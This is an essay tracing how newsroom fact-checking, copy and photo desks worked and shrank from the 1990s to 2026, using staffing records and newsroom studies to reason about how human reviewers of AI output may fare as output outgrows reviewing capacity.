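# What Happened to Newsroom Verification Desks, and What It Predicts for AI Oversight Roles

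## What verification desks did, and what AI oversight roles are

A verification desk is a unit in a news organisation that checks material other people have produced. Examples include a magazine's fact-checking department, a photo desk, and a newspaper's copy desk, whose editors read finished stories for language, logic, fact and legal risk. Newer examples are teams that use public material to work out where and when a video was filmed. Many of the older desks shrank after the 1990s, as news organisations published more and earned less. Companies and public bodies now appoint people to check the work of artificial intelligence. These people face a similar difficulty, because software can produce text, code and decisions much faster than anyone can read them. The history of the desks may therefore suggest what will happen to the new jobs.

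### How checking became a separate job

In the early twentieth century, some American publishers began to pay people solely to look for mistakes, which reporters and editors had always done alongside their other work. Ralph Pulitzer, publisher of the New York *World*, founded a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play in 1913 and put Isaac White in charge of it. White handled complaints and tracked who made errors to find repeat offenders. Tate's *What do ombudsmen do?* recounts his best-known discovery. White asked the paper's maritime reporter why the crew had saved a ship's cat in each of half a dozen shipwreck stories. The reporter explained that one of the ships really had carried a cat, and that editors at rival papers had scolded their reporters for missing it, so from then on all the reporters put in a cat.

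White learned this after the stories were published. *The Rise and Fall of Facts* (2019), an essay in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes the bureau's work of pursuing fakery and printing apologies as "mostly retroactive." This is correction after publication, in which someone fixes an error that readers, sources or staff have reported. Checking before publication, when a reviewer can still change or stop an item, came a decade later.

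*Here's How the First Fact-Checkers Were Able to Do Their Jobs* (Fabry, 2017) traces the occupation to Nancy Ford, the first checker at *Time*, which Henry Luce and Briton Hadden launched in 1923. They hired Ford to clip newspapers for the writers, and she soon began verifying names and dates in finished articles, often by telephoning the New York Public Library. By the end of the year the magazine had three researchers, all women. A memo Hadden wrote in August 1927 describes how the checker put a colored dot over every word, so anyone who looked at the page later could see how much of it rested on trust. The dot was red if a reference book or other authority confirmed the word, black if the source was a newspaper, and green if nobody could check the word or the checker had accepted it on the author's say-so.

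*The New Yorker* began rigorous checking in the same year, after it ran a profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay with so many errors that her mother threatened to sue for libel. Other national magazines followed. *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) describes a formal checking stage as standard across North American magazines before the cuts at the end of the century. Most daily newspapers had no dedicated checkers and relied on copy editors, who had many other duties.

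### A magazine check, step by step

In *Word by Word, Line by Line*, Rolzhausen (2023) told subscribers of *The Atlantic* how she checked a passage of "What ISIS Really Wants", Graeme Wood's long 2015 article for the magazine. She first reads the piece several times and learns about the topic. The author then annotates the text with sources or walks her through it, and she asks which parts worry the author most.

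Many magazines ask the writer for more than that. The research editors interviewed for *Where Do Facts Matter?* (Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin, 2018) expect notes, recordings, primary documents and contact details for every person in the story, so that a checker can in effect report it again. *The New Yorker* adopted this practice late. In *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, a 2002 lecture, Canby, then head of the department, recalls that writers used to supply books, clippings and phone numbers but kept their notes to themselves. Then the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued Janet Malcolm and the magazine, alleging that she had rearranged and even invented his words. A court cleared Malcolm in 1994, and after that the department insisted on notes, tapes and transcripts.

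With the material in hand, the checker marks up the text. Rolzhausen prints it with wide margins, underlines every fact in red pencil and flags the legally dangerous passages for a triple check. Names, quotations and generalisations all count as facts. Because people take time to reply, the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fact-checking 101* recommends contacting sources early and clearing the easier facts while waiting.

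Rolzhausen found problems in the article through her calls. One of Wood's main sources was Musa Cerantonio, an Australian who had guided foreigners towards the Islamic State. Wood had attributed a claim to Cerantonio's friends. When Rolzhausen asked about it, Cerantonio told her that the person was only someone he talked to in chat rooms, and she and Wood rewrote the line. Another sentence described leaders who failed to appoint a caliphate as removing themselves from Islam. Rolzhausen read it to Anjem Choudary, a British preacher who supported the group, and Cole Bunzel, a Princeton scholar of its ideology, and both thought the wording too strong. Cerantonio had originally said it to Wood, but he gave a milder version when Rolzhausen asked him directly. Checking the article against accurate notes would not have caught this problem, since the notes would have recorded what Cerantonio first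 said.

Magazines disagree about whether checkers should go over quotations with the people quoted. Rolzhausen does. Canby's checkers confirmed the information in a quotation but never read it to the speaker, because people who dislike how they sound will try to take their words back. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) reports that 19 editors forbade anyone to share any unpublished material with sources.

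Finally, the checker returns to the author with queries and, if possible, replacement wording for each. When Rolzhausen cannot think of an easy fix, she often concludes that she has not yet understood the problem.

Published accounts are vaguer about who decides when the writer and the checker still disagree. At *The Atlantic*, a source who objects to a quotation cannot block it. Lawyers read contentious copy, and at some magazines they read the whole issue. In newsrooms where reporters check their own stories, the legal department has the last word, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Canby describes his checkers as diplomats who try not to obstruct publication, and he attributes their success to the support of successive editors. It seems that the checker raises the problem and someone more senior settles it. The checker has the backing of a rule that covers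 the whole issue. One research editor told Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin, "We don't go to print if we don't have it fact checked."

This complete check was never universal. Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin approached 17 magazines with strong reputations for checking and spoke to editors at 11, who described their own departments. Borel and colleagues surveyed science outlets more broadly and found that 34 percent used dedicated fact-checkers and 15 percent used copy editors. About half left checking to the writers and editors of the stories.

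### Copy desks and photo desks

A copy desk did a lighter check on far more material. A newspaper story went from the reporter to one or two assigning editors, then to the copy desk, then back. *What Exactly Is a Copy Editor?*, a guide on the copy-editing website The Slot, describes how work moved through the desk. A rank-and-file copy editor, called the "rim" editor, edited the story and wrote the headline and usually the photo captions. The "slot", normally the desk's chief, then reviewed the work and released it for typesetting. Some slots reread the entire story, while others, depending on the paper and the hour, looked at only the headline and perhaps the opening paragraph. Copy editors might check spellings, statistics and geography against written sources, but they did not usually telephone the people in the story.

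Copy editors at the *Washington Post* could not make a change of substance without consulting the reporter or the assigning editor. In *When the 'Last Line of Defense' Failed*, Williams (1978) describes handling an article there about a man whose church had ordered everyone to shun him. He thought readers would wonder whether the man's wife was still sleeping with him, so he went to the editor, who had cut that detail as irrelevant. They argued briefly and the editor gave way. Williams added "Even his wife will not sleep with him" and went home. At five the next morning, he realised how it would read. He had found a real gap in the story, but nobody caught the problem with his addition before the article went to press.

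A photo desk checks who took the picture, when and where, whether the caption matches, and whether anyone has altered the image. Associated Press guidance tells staff to look for the original source, run a reverse image search, compare reports from trusted media, and leave the material out if any doubt remains. According to Poynter (2012), the agency checked video from members of the public by confirming the original source and having regional experts compare the footage with known places and events. It still labelled such video as impossible to verify absolutely.

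The Associated Press has written standards on photo manipulation. Editors may crop a photograph or adjust its tone, but they may not blur the background or even remove red eye. In March 2024 Kensington Palace issued a family portrait of the Princess of Wales, saying little about it beyond the photographer, the place and the week. *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo* (Melley, 2024) reports that close study showed misalignments, including one where Princess Charlotte's hand met her sleeve. By early evening the Associated Press, Getty, Reuters and AFP had withdrawn the picture, and the Associated Press had told clients to delete it. By the end of the day the photograph had almost 50 million views on X. The desks applied their standards correctly, but only after they had distributed the picture and the palace had published it.

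### What made a desk work

Independence from the author is the most obvious condition. Borel and colleagues argue that writers and editors who have spent weeks on a story are too close to it to judge their own sources. Vento, in *As copy desks vanish, ‘the stakes are higher’ for newsrooms*, quotes a similar argument for copy editors from Merrill Perlman, a former director of copy at *The New York Times*, who calls the copy editor "the disinterested party" in a process where everyone else has a stake. In practice, checkers were not always fully independent. *Time*'s researchers gathered background for an article early in the week and checked the finished text at the end of the week, so they were partly checking their own work.

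An independent reader also needs access to the underlying material. When *The New Yorker* excerpted *A Bright Shining Lie*, Neil Sheehan's book on the Vietnam War, Canby and a colleague travelled to Washington to use Sheehan's sources, which filled 25 industrial file cabinets at his home. They found nothing to correct. But access does not guarantee a correct story. For *Time*'s profile of the management writer Peter Drucker, the checker asked what kind of dog he owned, and Drucker called his lame, half-blind beagle a "hunting dog". The writer turned this into a ferocious German shepherd. According to *The Rise and Fall of Facts*, Drucker concluded that the writer did not understand the facts and the researcher did not understand the story.

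The desk could also hold an item back. If a query at *Time* went unanswered, the checker and the author had to agree on new wording, and a magazine that refused to print unchecked copy gave its checkers leverage they lacked as individuals. But *Time*'s weekly error reports did not assign blame according to authority, since they criticised the checker and spared the better-paid man who had written the mistake. Canby's department called the same habit among readers the "Shoot-the-Fact-Checker Syndrome".

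Everything else depended on how long checkers had for each item. *Discover* magazine gave them three to four hours for a 235-word item and up to 25 hours for a 3,100-word feature, or about 124 words an hour. Exceptional stories took much longer. Poynter's *New Yorker sent Scientologists 971 fact-checking queries* describes one article by Lawrence Wright that occupied five checkers and led to an eight-hour meeting with the Church of Scientology's lawyers and others. Under Tina Brown, who edited *The New Yorker* in the 1990s, articles of up to 12,000 words arrived on a Thursday to close the following Wednesday. At *Discover*'s pace, one person would need nearly 100 hours to check the longest of them, which helps to explain why Canby assigned teams and why they sometimes worked all night. Cross (2025), who sold a mountain bike to pay for a checker, puts the usual starting rate at $50 an hour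 in *How to work with fact checkers*, so a 25-hour check costs $1,250.

These conditions also separate in-house checking from the better-known fact-checking of politicians. PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and similar organisations examine statements that are already public and publish a verdict. Graves and Amazeen cite a count of 149 such operations in 53 countries in February 2018. Their staff are independent of the speaker, but they cannot demand the speaker's notes or stop the speech. Because the two kinds of checker do different work, growth in public fact-checking does not show that in-house desks are healthy.

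### AI oversight roles

Someone in an AI oversight role reviews, approves, samples or audits what an AI system produces or does. The law requires these roles in some fields, and employers create them by choice in others. Three invented but ordinary cases show the range.

An insurance company employee reads letters to customers that a language model has drafted, corrects them and sends them out. This is close to a copy editor's job, because the employee did not write the draft and can refuse to send it. But the employee may have less access to the evidence behind the text. A magazine checker can ask for the tape of an interview, whereas a model's draft may come with no record of how the model arrived at a sentence. If the employee asks the model to explain, the explanation also has to be checked.

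At another firm, an operator supervises an AI agent, software that carries out a multi-step task on its own. The agent pauses before it makes a payment or deletes a file, and the operator clicks to allow or refuse. Engineers call this a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect. This gives the operator the power to hold an item, but whether the operator has time to use it depends on how many requests arrive in an hour and how much of the agent's work each request shows.

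An auditor at a public agency might take 200 of the 40,000 decisions a system made last month, redo them by hand and report how many were wrong. The auditor can spend as long on each case as a magazine checker would and is independent of the people who built the system, but the decisions have already reached the public. Isaac White had the same problem at the *World*. He could identify invented cat rescues and discipline the reporters, but only after the stories had been published.

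All three run into trouble when output grows and the number of reviewers does not. Reviewing capacity is the amount of material a group can properly check in a given time, and the checked share is the fraction of all output that gets a proper check. Suppose a magazine employs three checkers for 40 hours a week each, and a full check of one feature takes 25 hours. They can check almost five features a week. If the magazine starts to publish 24 a week, they can fully check one in five, or spend five hours on each and miss errors that take longer to find. The magazine could also hire a dozen more checkers, publish less, or stop checking before publication and rely on corrections. Newsrooms faced this choice when they moved online, and an organisation that adopts AI faces it as soon as the software writes faster than its staff can read.

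Using the newsroom record to predict the outcome is an argument from analogy. It is strongest on the arithmetic of hours and items just described, which is the same whether a person or a program wrote the text. It is weaker elsewhere. A reporter can lose a job for inventing a detail, and a checker can learn over the years which writers to distrust, but an AI system may change with its next update. Software can also take over part of the checking, which no machine could do for Nancy Ford. And newsrooms cut their desks while their income was falling, so the record mixes the effects of rising volume and lost money. A firm that adopts AI may be growing, and could afford reviewers that a struggling magazine could not.

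## Staffing records: how the desks shrank, 1990s to 2026

### Magazine checkers

In the autumn of 1996, the American news weeklies *Time* and *Newsweek* cut back their fact-checking departments, according to Craig Silverman's book on media errors, excerpted by Poynter (2012). *Newsweek* offered its checkers a buyout or a new job as a "reporter-researcher", who checked parts of stories but also reported and occasionally wrote. *Time* checked fewer stories and relied on authors to check the rest. An arts writer there recalled on ArtsJournal (2018) that the magazine called such articles "self-checked". In practice nobody checked them, although a copy editor sometimes asked about an odd-looking name.

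Managers at the two magazines gave different reasons for the change. An assistant managing editor at *Newsweek* said that money had nothing to do with it, that the former checkers were happier, and that the magazine now had more reporters. Marta Dorion, the chief of reporters at *Time*, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 1997 that the decision was "entirely budgetary" and admitted to "some bad errors" that the old system would have prevented.

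*Newsweek* made its own bad error within months. In a May 1997 special issue on children, it told parents that five-month-old babies could safely feed themselves zwieback toast and chunks of raw carrot, which can choke an infant. The magazine recalled several hundred thousand copies and rushed corrected ones to newsstands, hospitals and doctors' offices. Its spokesperson said a copy editor had introduced the mistake while working on two articles at once. Silverman attributes the error to the loss of the checkers, which is plausible, but they would have caught it only if one of them had read the page after the copy editor finished with it.

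Silverman's book, first published in 2007, said that *Time* had closed its research department. When an excerpt appeared online, the company replied that it still employed full-time checkers, and he corrected the post. The magazine had narrowed its checking but kept the department. That kind of change is much harder to see from outside than a closure, which limits how far accounts like his can be trusted.

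### What the newspaper census counted

Newspapers left fuller records. From 1978 the American Society of News Editors ran a yearly census of full-time journalists at American dailies, mainly to track how many belonged to minority groups. Anderson (2013), in *At newspapers, photographers feel the brunt of job cuts*, compared its figures for 2000 and 2012. The number of photographers, artists and videographers fell 43 percent, from 6,171 to 3,493. Reporters and writers fell 32 percent, from 25,593 to 17,422. Copy editors, layout editors and online producers, whom the census counted together, fell 27 percent, from 10,901 to 7,980.

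The copy group rose from about 43 to 46 per 100 reporters, while visual staff fell from about 24 to 20, which suggests that publishers did not cut copy editing first. The American Press Institute's *How many men and women were in each newsroom job over time?* gives yearly counts. The Society labelled each census by its release date, so the table below moves those figures back one year to match Anderson's.

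| Year | Reporters | Visual staff | Copy group | Visual staff per 100 reporters | Copy group per 100 reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 25,593 | 6,171 | 10,901 | 24 | 43 |
| 2006 | 24,286 | 5,759 | 11,159 | 24 | 46 |
| 2010 | 18,523 | 4,263 | 7,996 | 23 | 43 |
| 2011 | 18,091 | 3,543 | 8,866 | 20 | 49 |
| 2012 | 17,422 | 3,493 | 7,980 | 20 | 46 |
| 2014 | 15,155 | 2,806 | 6,967 | 19 | 46 |

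The makeup of the copy group changed over time. In 2000 it consisted of copy editors and layout editors. The 2006 figures added online producers, and from 2011 the group combined copy editors with a new category of producers and designers. In 2011 the group grew by 870 people, while visual staff fell by 720, or 17 percent, and newspapers as a whole lost about 1,000 journalists. Some newspapers probably moved designers they had previously listed as artists into the copy group. If so, the census overstates the loss of photographers and understates the loss of copy editors, and nearly all the difference between the two recorded losses arose in that one year. From 2000 to 2010 the three groups shrank at similar rates, with visual staff down 31 percent, reporters 28 percent and the copy group 27 percent.

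The definitions stayed the same between 2006 and 2010, when newspapers made their deepest cuts. In those four years the copy group fell 28 percent, visual staff 26 percent and reporters 24 percent. David Boardman, then the Society's president and a former executive editor of *The Seattle Times*, told Poynter (2014) that his paper and many others had tried to protect reporters and front-line editors, so copy editing and layout took a larger share of the cuts. The figures give his account some support, but the difference is small, and they don't suggest that publishers dismantled copy editing while sparing everyone else.

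The 46 percent fall in copy editors reported by Beaujon (2013), from 10,676 in 2002 to 5,675 in 2012, seems to compare two different groups. Columbia Journalism Review's *Typos are only a hint* (2017) repeated that the number had fallen by almost half. The 2002 figure is the Society's total for copy and layout editors together. The 2012 figure seems to cover copy editors alone, because the whole copy group in that year's release numbered 8,866, and the American Press Institute's *How were journalists of color represented across different newsroom roles?* lists copy editors separately from producers and designers from 2012 on. Comparing the two mixed groups gives a fall of 17 percent. The fall among copy editors alone depends on how many of the 10,676 were layout editors, which the census did not record. If a quarter were, the number of copy editors fell by 29 percent, about the same as for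 reporters.

Even a perfect count of copy editors would not show how much work each one had. The census did not record how many stories newspapers published, and during these years the copy group took on the website as well as the printed paper. ACES's *The evolution of the "copy editor"* reproduces a job advertisement for someone to edit local, wire and sports copy, write headlines, coordinate page design with a regional desk, and adapt stories for digital readers. The job also required experience with search-engine headlines and social media. The former copy editor who quotes the advertisement says it sounds like his old job with far more work.

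This could lower the share of stories checked even as the ratio of copy staff to reporters rose. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 reporters produced 100 stories a day in 2000 and 43 copy staff handled them, or 2.3 stories each. If the same number of reporters produced 150 items a day in 2012, 46 copy staff would have 3.3 each, plus the new duties. Each item would get less attention, although the paper would have more copy staff per reporter.

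### Editing hubs

People who edited a newspaper from outside its building were also hard to count in the census. A company that owns many papers can move their copy editors and page designers into one office, called an editing hub, which prepares pages for all the papers. By 2017, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, the chains Gannett and GateHouse had removed most of their local copy editors and set up hubs, often far from the papers they served. McClatchy had combined the copy editing of its newspapers in the Carolinas.

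A hub can increase reviewing capacity, since one person can edit a wire story once for ten papers. It probably also loses some local knowledge. An editor three states away is unlikely to notice when a reporter writes that a street runs east and it actually runs north.

Hubs can make transferred jobs look like lost ones. A paper that sends six copy editors to a hub loses six people from its own newsroom, but the chain may still employ four of them. Poynter (2013) reported that papers decided for themselves whether to include their share of hub staff in the census for 2012. A year later the Society added 17 hubs to the count, but it never measured them satisfactorily. Partly for this reason, it stopped estimating the total number of newspaper journalists in 2016.

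Incomplete participation also weakened the survey. American Society of News Editors' *Total and minority newsroom employment declines in 2011* (2012) reports that 985 of 1,386 dailies replied, a record 71 percent, and that researchers projected figures for the rest from papers of similar circulation. The following year, *USA Today* and the *Los Angeles Times* were among those that did not respond. Adam Maksl, who administered the survey, told Poynter (2016) that its totals "were always just an approximation". They are precise enough to establish that newspapers lost about a third of their journalists between 2000 and 2012, but probably not to establish a difference of three copy editors per 100 reporters.

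### Photographers and photo editors

Announcements by individual employers are more precise about who left. In May 2013 the *Chicago Sun-Times* dismissed its entire photography department of 28 people. That November the *Times Herald-Record* in Middletown, New York, laid off its last four photographers, citing new technologies and economic realities. Anderson also notes that CNN had attributed earlier cuts partly to pictures and video from the public, and that an official of the National Press Photographers Association thought veteran photographers were tempting targets because of their relatively high salaries.

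Losing photographers gives a verification desk more work, but it is not the same as losing the desk, because photo editors check the pictures. When a staff photographer files a picture, the editor knows who took it and can ask where and when. If the newspaper uses a picture from a stranger's phone instead, the editor has to find out all three, and the stranger may be hard to reach.

On February 4, 2026, the *Washington Post* dismissed all eight of its staff photographers and eight of the fourteen editors on its photo desk, according to Fstoppers' *Washington Post Eliminates All Staff Photographers* (2026). The newspaper had employed about 35 staff photographers in 1996. PetaPixel's *Staff Photographers at The Washington Post All Lose Their Jobs* (2026) carried the photographers' association's first count of nine photographers and half of a dozen editors, which the association corrected within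 a day. The American Society of Media Photographers also reports eight of fourteen editors in ASMP (2026). Early reports put the wider layoffs at roughly 300 of about 800 journalists, while the union's own count was between 350 and 375 of about 790.

The savings from cutting the eight photographers were modest. The paper's last advertisement for the job offered a salary of $92,600 to $138,800. Fstoppers added average US employer spending on benefits and estimated that all eight cost $1.06 million to $1.59 million a year. The actual salaries are not public, but even the higher figure is small beside the cost of several hundred journalists.

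The *Post* still prints photographs, which come from freelancers, a photojournalism fellow and the wire services. The Associated Press alone distributed 1.34 million photos in 2025, about 3,670 a day. A newspaper that uses these photos relies on the agency's photo desk to check them, and it will publish whatever errors that desk misses unless its own remaining editors catch them. Clients already had the Princess of Wales portrait when the agencies withdrew it.

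In November 2026 the Associated Press told its union that it would eliminate eight photo editing jobs in the United States and hire replacements in India (Katz 2026, *AP News Labor Group Blasts Agency's Photo Layoffs in Move to India*). The union says that this breaks its contract and wants an arbitrator to rule. The move would reduce the number of photo editors in American staffing records by eight, even if the agency checked as many pictures as before. In the same month, Roush (2026), in *ACBJ laying off staff photographers*, reported that American City Business Journals, which runs 45 local business titles, would lay off about a dozen photographers and let them freelance.

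### The New York Times copy desk

The most contested closure was at *The New York Times*, which was gaining readers. On May 31, 2017, Dean Baquet, the executive editor, and Joseph Kahn, the managing editor, offered buyouts intended mainly to reduce the number of editors. They proposed to merge the copy editors with the "backfield" editors, who worked with reporters to develop stories, into one group responsible for everything.

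In a memo published by Poynter (2017), New York Times newsroom leaders praised the paper as the best edited in the world but said that too many editors touched the same stories, particularly routine ones. They called this "a vestige of an assembly-line structure" from the days of print deadlines and wrote, "It is costly and slows us down." Savings from cutting editing layers would pay for reporters. Management warned that it would turn to layoffs if too few people accepted buyouts, according to Fortune's *The New York Times Offers Some Employees Buyouts* (2017).

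The copy editors replied in June with a letter, reproduced in the NewsGuild of New York's *Copy Editors Stand Up to the New York Times* (2017). They wrote that management planned to leave 50 to 55 editing posts for a desk of 109 people, and that expecting the same quality from half the staff was "dumbfoundingly unrealistic". An internal report had recommended eliminating "low-value editing", which they took to mean theirs, and had described their work as only catching spelling and grammar mistakes. They said they also checked facts, reviewed sources and corrected misleading statements. Quoting a senior reporter, they called themselves the paper's immune system, protecting it from errors that were embarrassing or could lead to lawsuits. They accepted that their jobs had to change and asked mainly for more posts.

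The copy editors also disputed the evidence, describing the *Times*'s trials of the new system as an open failure. Reporters wrote separately to management that the trials were "flimsy, brief set-pieces, never truly tested under fire", as quoted in The Outline's *The revolution will not be proofread* (2017). Neither letter includes an error rate from the trials, nor does the editors' reply.

Baquet and Kahn answered the same day in a letter published by Poynter (2017). They said they were abolishing the free-standing copy desk, but every department would continue to edit copy. They claimed that the *Times* had far more editors than its competitors, relative to both reporters and stories published, and that it would still invest more in editing after the change. They said most of the copy desk would find new editing jobs, and that with limited money they preferred to spend more on recruiting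 talented journalists.

Management and the copy editors were partly arguing about different things. Management's figures concerned how many people edited, and on that measure the *Times* may well have stayed ahead of its rivals. But combining the jobs also removed the disinterested reader whom Merrill Perlman, the paper's former director of copy, describes. The copy editors were right that this was a loss, although their letter contains no measure of how often they caught a serious problem.

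More than 100 editors, mainly from the copy desk, applied for the new posts. In July management said most had succeeded and a small "but significant number" had not, according to Poynter (2017). The Outline reported a cut from 109 copy editors to fifty-some posts, and at least 81 buyout requests from journalists across the company by the end of the month. Two years later the paper set up a "flex" desk for style and standards.

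### The Texas Tribune copy desk

In August 2023 the *Texas Tribune*, a nonprofit news site, also laid off its whole copy desk, copy chief Emily Goldstein and copy editor Beth Bond. The Austin Chronicle's *Texas Tribune Lays Off Journalists and Entire Copy Desk* (2023) named both among those laid off. Poynter (2023) counted 11 layoffs in all, the first in the site's 14 years.

Here the financial cause is clear. Managers had budgeted for revenue to rise by 10 percent, but it fell 5 percent from the previous year, the Austin Chronicle later reported. They had also made new hires that staff considered hasty. The layoffs saved $1.1 million. Executives told staff that they had considered buyouts and furloughs but decided these would not be enough, according to Poynter, and the chief executive and the editor-in-chief each took a 10 percent pay cut. But the shortfall does not explain why managers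 cut the copy desk and kept other jobs. The chief executive, Sonal Shah, wrote that she wanted to invest in new formats, new tools and new communities, all of which meant producing or distributing more journalism.

### Where the checking went, and why managers cut it

These records all count jobs, but checking can continue after a job is cut. At one magazine, a checking team that had lost staff stopped checking the dense pages of fashion credits and handed them to the fashion department, its chief told the Columbia Journalism Review. At a weekly described in the same article, checkers had time only for "the basics", such as names and titles. A staffing table would show both changes as a smaller checking team, even though the fashion department may still have checked the credits it had written, while the weekly's harder facts went unchecked.

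The same problem affects newspapers. Elise De Los Santos, a former copy editor at the *Chicago Tribune*, told Vento that the paper moved some of the copy desk's work to social media staff and that more of the pressure fell on reporters. She also saw editing disappear because too few people remained to do it. "It's not like the paper got smaller overnight," she said. A reporter who now rereads a story twice does some of the copy editor's work, but a census would not show the change because the reporter's job title stays the same.

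It is hard to tell whether rising volume or falling revenue caused the cuts. The person who ran *Time*'s reporters said the reason there was money, and the *Texas Tribune* had a budget shortfall. Rising volume does not explain the cuts at the *Washington Post*. Its executive editor, Matt Murray, told staff in a memo that daily story output had "substantially fallen" over five years and that search traffic had dropped by nearly half in three (printed in full in Tobitt, *Washington Post to cut one-third of all staff*, 2026). But the newsroom had lost about 400 people in the four years before the layoffs, so the work of each remaining editor could still have grown. Michael Brice-Saddler, a departing reporter, summed up his instructions as "Write faster, publish more, make no mistakes" in Columbia Journalism Review's *What the Post Cuts Will Do* (2026).

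*The New York Times* offers the best evidence that lost revenue is not the whole explanation. Its copy editors noted in 2017 that readers were subscribing in record numbers, and *Jeff Bezos' mass layoffs at the Washington Post* (Bauder, 2026) reports that the Times doubled its staff over the following decade or so. Advertising was shrinking, and Baquet and Kahn complained of limited resources, but they had money to hire and chose to spend it on people who would produce journalism. A company that is growing because of AI will also have to choose between paying for more output and paying someone to check it, and this evidence suggests it could cut its reviewers without being short of money.

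## Studies inside newsrooms: what checkers do when output outgrows them

Researchers sat beside checkers or interviewed them to learn what they did after staff cuts, which staffing records don't show. The earliest detailed study dates from the 1980s, before the big cuts, and shows what a full check covered.

### What a full check examined

In 1986 and 1987 Susan Shapiro spent five weeks watching 13 research editors check 15 stories at two newsmagazines and a sports magazine. In *Caution! This Article Has Not Been Fact Checked* (1990), a working paper for the American Bar Foundation, she reported that they queried the text about three times per column inch and investigated half of the words that reached print. She also noted that magazines wrote, edited and checked most stories in the last 48 hours before publication.

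She sorted the points they checked into four groups, ranging from objective facts, such as names and dates, to subjective matters, such as inferences, generalisations and descriptions of what someone was thinking. Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin give her percentages, and multiplying them out produces the last column of this table.

| Kind of point | Share of points checked | Judged correct | Points not accepted, per 100 checked |
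|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly objective | 16% | 80% | 3 |
| Relatively objective | 35% | 78% | 8 |
| Less objective | 24% | 53% | 11 |
| Subjective | 25% | 43% | 14 |

The checkers declined to accept about 36 of every 100 points. Checking only names and dates would have found about 3 of those, and checking both objective groups would have found 11. The other 25 involved judgment.

These figures come from only fifteen stories, and "correct" was the checker's own verdict. A checker who found a generalisation too strong had not necessarily found an error, and a wrong date can do more harm than a loose inference. But the gap between 80 percent and 43 percent is large enough that the pattern probably holds.

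An incident at *Toronto Life* shows how a passage can contain a subjective error even when the fact it states is correct. Lucas's *A Checkered Present* describes how Veronica Cusack, the magazine's chief of research, checked a story accusing an organisation of falsely claiming to be a registered charity. The writer's proof was a photocopied government form with a number on a line that should have been blank. The typeface looked odd to Cusack, so she went to see the original. An official explained that the office stamped a number on every form it received, and the stamp had happened to land on that line. The writer still wanted to print that there was a number on the line, which was true and would have passed a check of names and figures. Cusack held out, and the passage came out of the story.

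The subjective points failed almost three times as often as the clearly objective ones (57 percent against 20), so a hurried checker who starts with them finds more errors per hour only if each takes less than about three times as long to check. Looking up a date may take a minute, while testing a generalisation can take several phone calls. Checking only the clearly objective points could therefore find more errors per hour and still leave most of a story's errors in place.

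Noticing that a subjective claim needs checking also takes experience. One research editor told Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin that new checkers verify the spellings but miss "what the real purpose is". Another magazine gave its interns two hours of training before they started.

The same reasoning would apply to reviewers of AI output only if AI makes similar kinds of mistakes to reporters. Reporters have usually spoken to the people in a story, which helps them get names and dates right. A language model has not, so a quick lookup might catch a larger share of its errors.

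### Two attempts at a lighter check

Lucas describes two Canadian magazines that tried a narrower check in the 1990s. One of them, *Canadian Business*, went from monthly to twice monthly in September 1997, which nearly doubled its copy, and told its checkers to verify only titles, dates and company names. Editors were supposed to mark anything else that needed attention, but according to Pat Ireland, who had checked facts since the mid-1960s, they never did. "You never know what you're leaving out," she said. Within weeks she and her colleagues went back to checking as many facts as they could, starting with the most important.

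Ireland used to have three or four days to check a major story, and now she had one. The managing editor said checkers would no longer confirm details such as whether someone really owned a blue-and-white seersucker suit, but the magazine still held them responsible for any error that got through.

*Maclean's*, owned by the same company, had told its checkers in 1992 to "light check" stories by its most experienced writers. It dropped the experiment because writers were spending too long checking their own work and the checkers did not trust the process. Light checking saved less labour than managers had hoped because it moved some of the work to the writers, who then took longer to start their next story.

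### What magazines did with their websites

By 2010 most magazines were also publishing material that never appeared in print. Victor Navasky and Evan Lerner surveyed consumer magazines about this material for the Columbia Journalism Review, and 665 out of about 3,000 replied. Fifty-seven percent said they checked online-only material the same way as print, and 27 percent said they checked it less rigorously. Another 8 percent checked print but not online-only material, and 8 percent checked nothing. Copy editing had slipped further, with 11 percent doing none for web-only material and 48 percent doing it less rigorously than for print, according to the Canadian Journalism Foundation's summary of the survey.

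Sites with more than 50,000 visitors a month checked less rigorously than smaller ones, which fits the idea that checking suffers as output grows. But larger magazines were also more likely to put a web editor in charge of content, and checking was weaker under web editors. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Tangled Web*, Navasky reports that 40 percent of respondents described checking as less rigorous when a web editor made the decisions. Columbia Journalism Review's *Breaking Out the Wite-Out* (2010) reports that 54 percent of sites run by web editors corrected major errors without telling readers, compared with 46 percent of those run by print editors. The survey cannot separate the effect of volume from that of who was in charge. Respondents also described their own standards, so the true figures may well be worse.

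In February and March 2016, Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin interviewed the research editors of their 11 magazines by phone for 30 to 45 minutes each, promising anonymity. Eight of the magazines did not routinely check web stories. Of those, three checked nothing online, and five checked only long investigative pieces, which they rarely ran. The other three magazines used a short check of objective facts, which one editor described as putting extra weight on names, titles, chronologies, quotations and figures the writer had calculated. These are mostly the kinds of point that Shapiro's checkers had found most reliable.

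Most of the departments had half or a third as many checkers as before, but they still checked the whole print issue. They did this by working nights and weekends, and sometimes by lowering their standards. One magazine no longer required three good sources for every fact, as it once had. At another, senior editors had shortened the schedule so that the printed magazine could respond to the news.

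The 11 magazines are not representative, so the two studies don't establish a trend from 57 percent to almost none. But all 11 were known for careful checking, so it is more striking that so few checked their websites. The websites also reached more people. *Mother Jones*, for example, had a print circulation of about 215,000 and 1.3 million website visitors a month.

In Columbia Journalism Review's *Magazines find there’s little time to fact-check online*, some editors described how their magazines checked online work. *Mother Jones* gave news commentary an "express" check of names, numbers, titles and timelines. *Wired* generally did not check original web stories, since an idea pitched in the morning could be live by the afternoon, but trained fact-checkers wrote most of them. At *The Nation*, the editor spot-checked some pieces and asked the writer to do the same.

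In contrast to the other two studies, Borel and colleagues found that digital science publications were slightly more likely than print ones to do a formal check, 68 percent against 66. They compared separate publications, some of them digital magazines that run long features, while the other two studies compared the print and web sides of the same magazine. Outlets can publish online and still check properly. The difficulty seems to be short, fast items. Borel and colleagues also found that outlets put more checking into long features than into short news, and that about half of outlets did not check material they had aggregated from elsewhere.

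### British newspapers and the tripling claim

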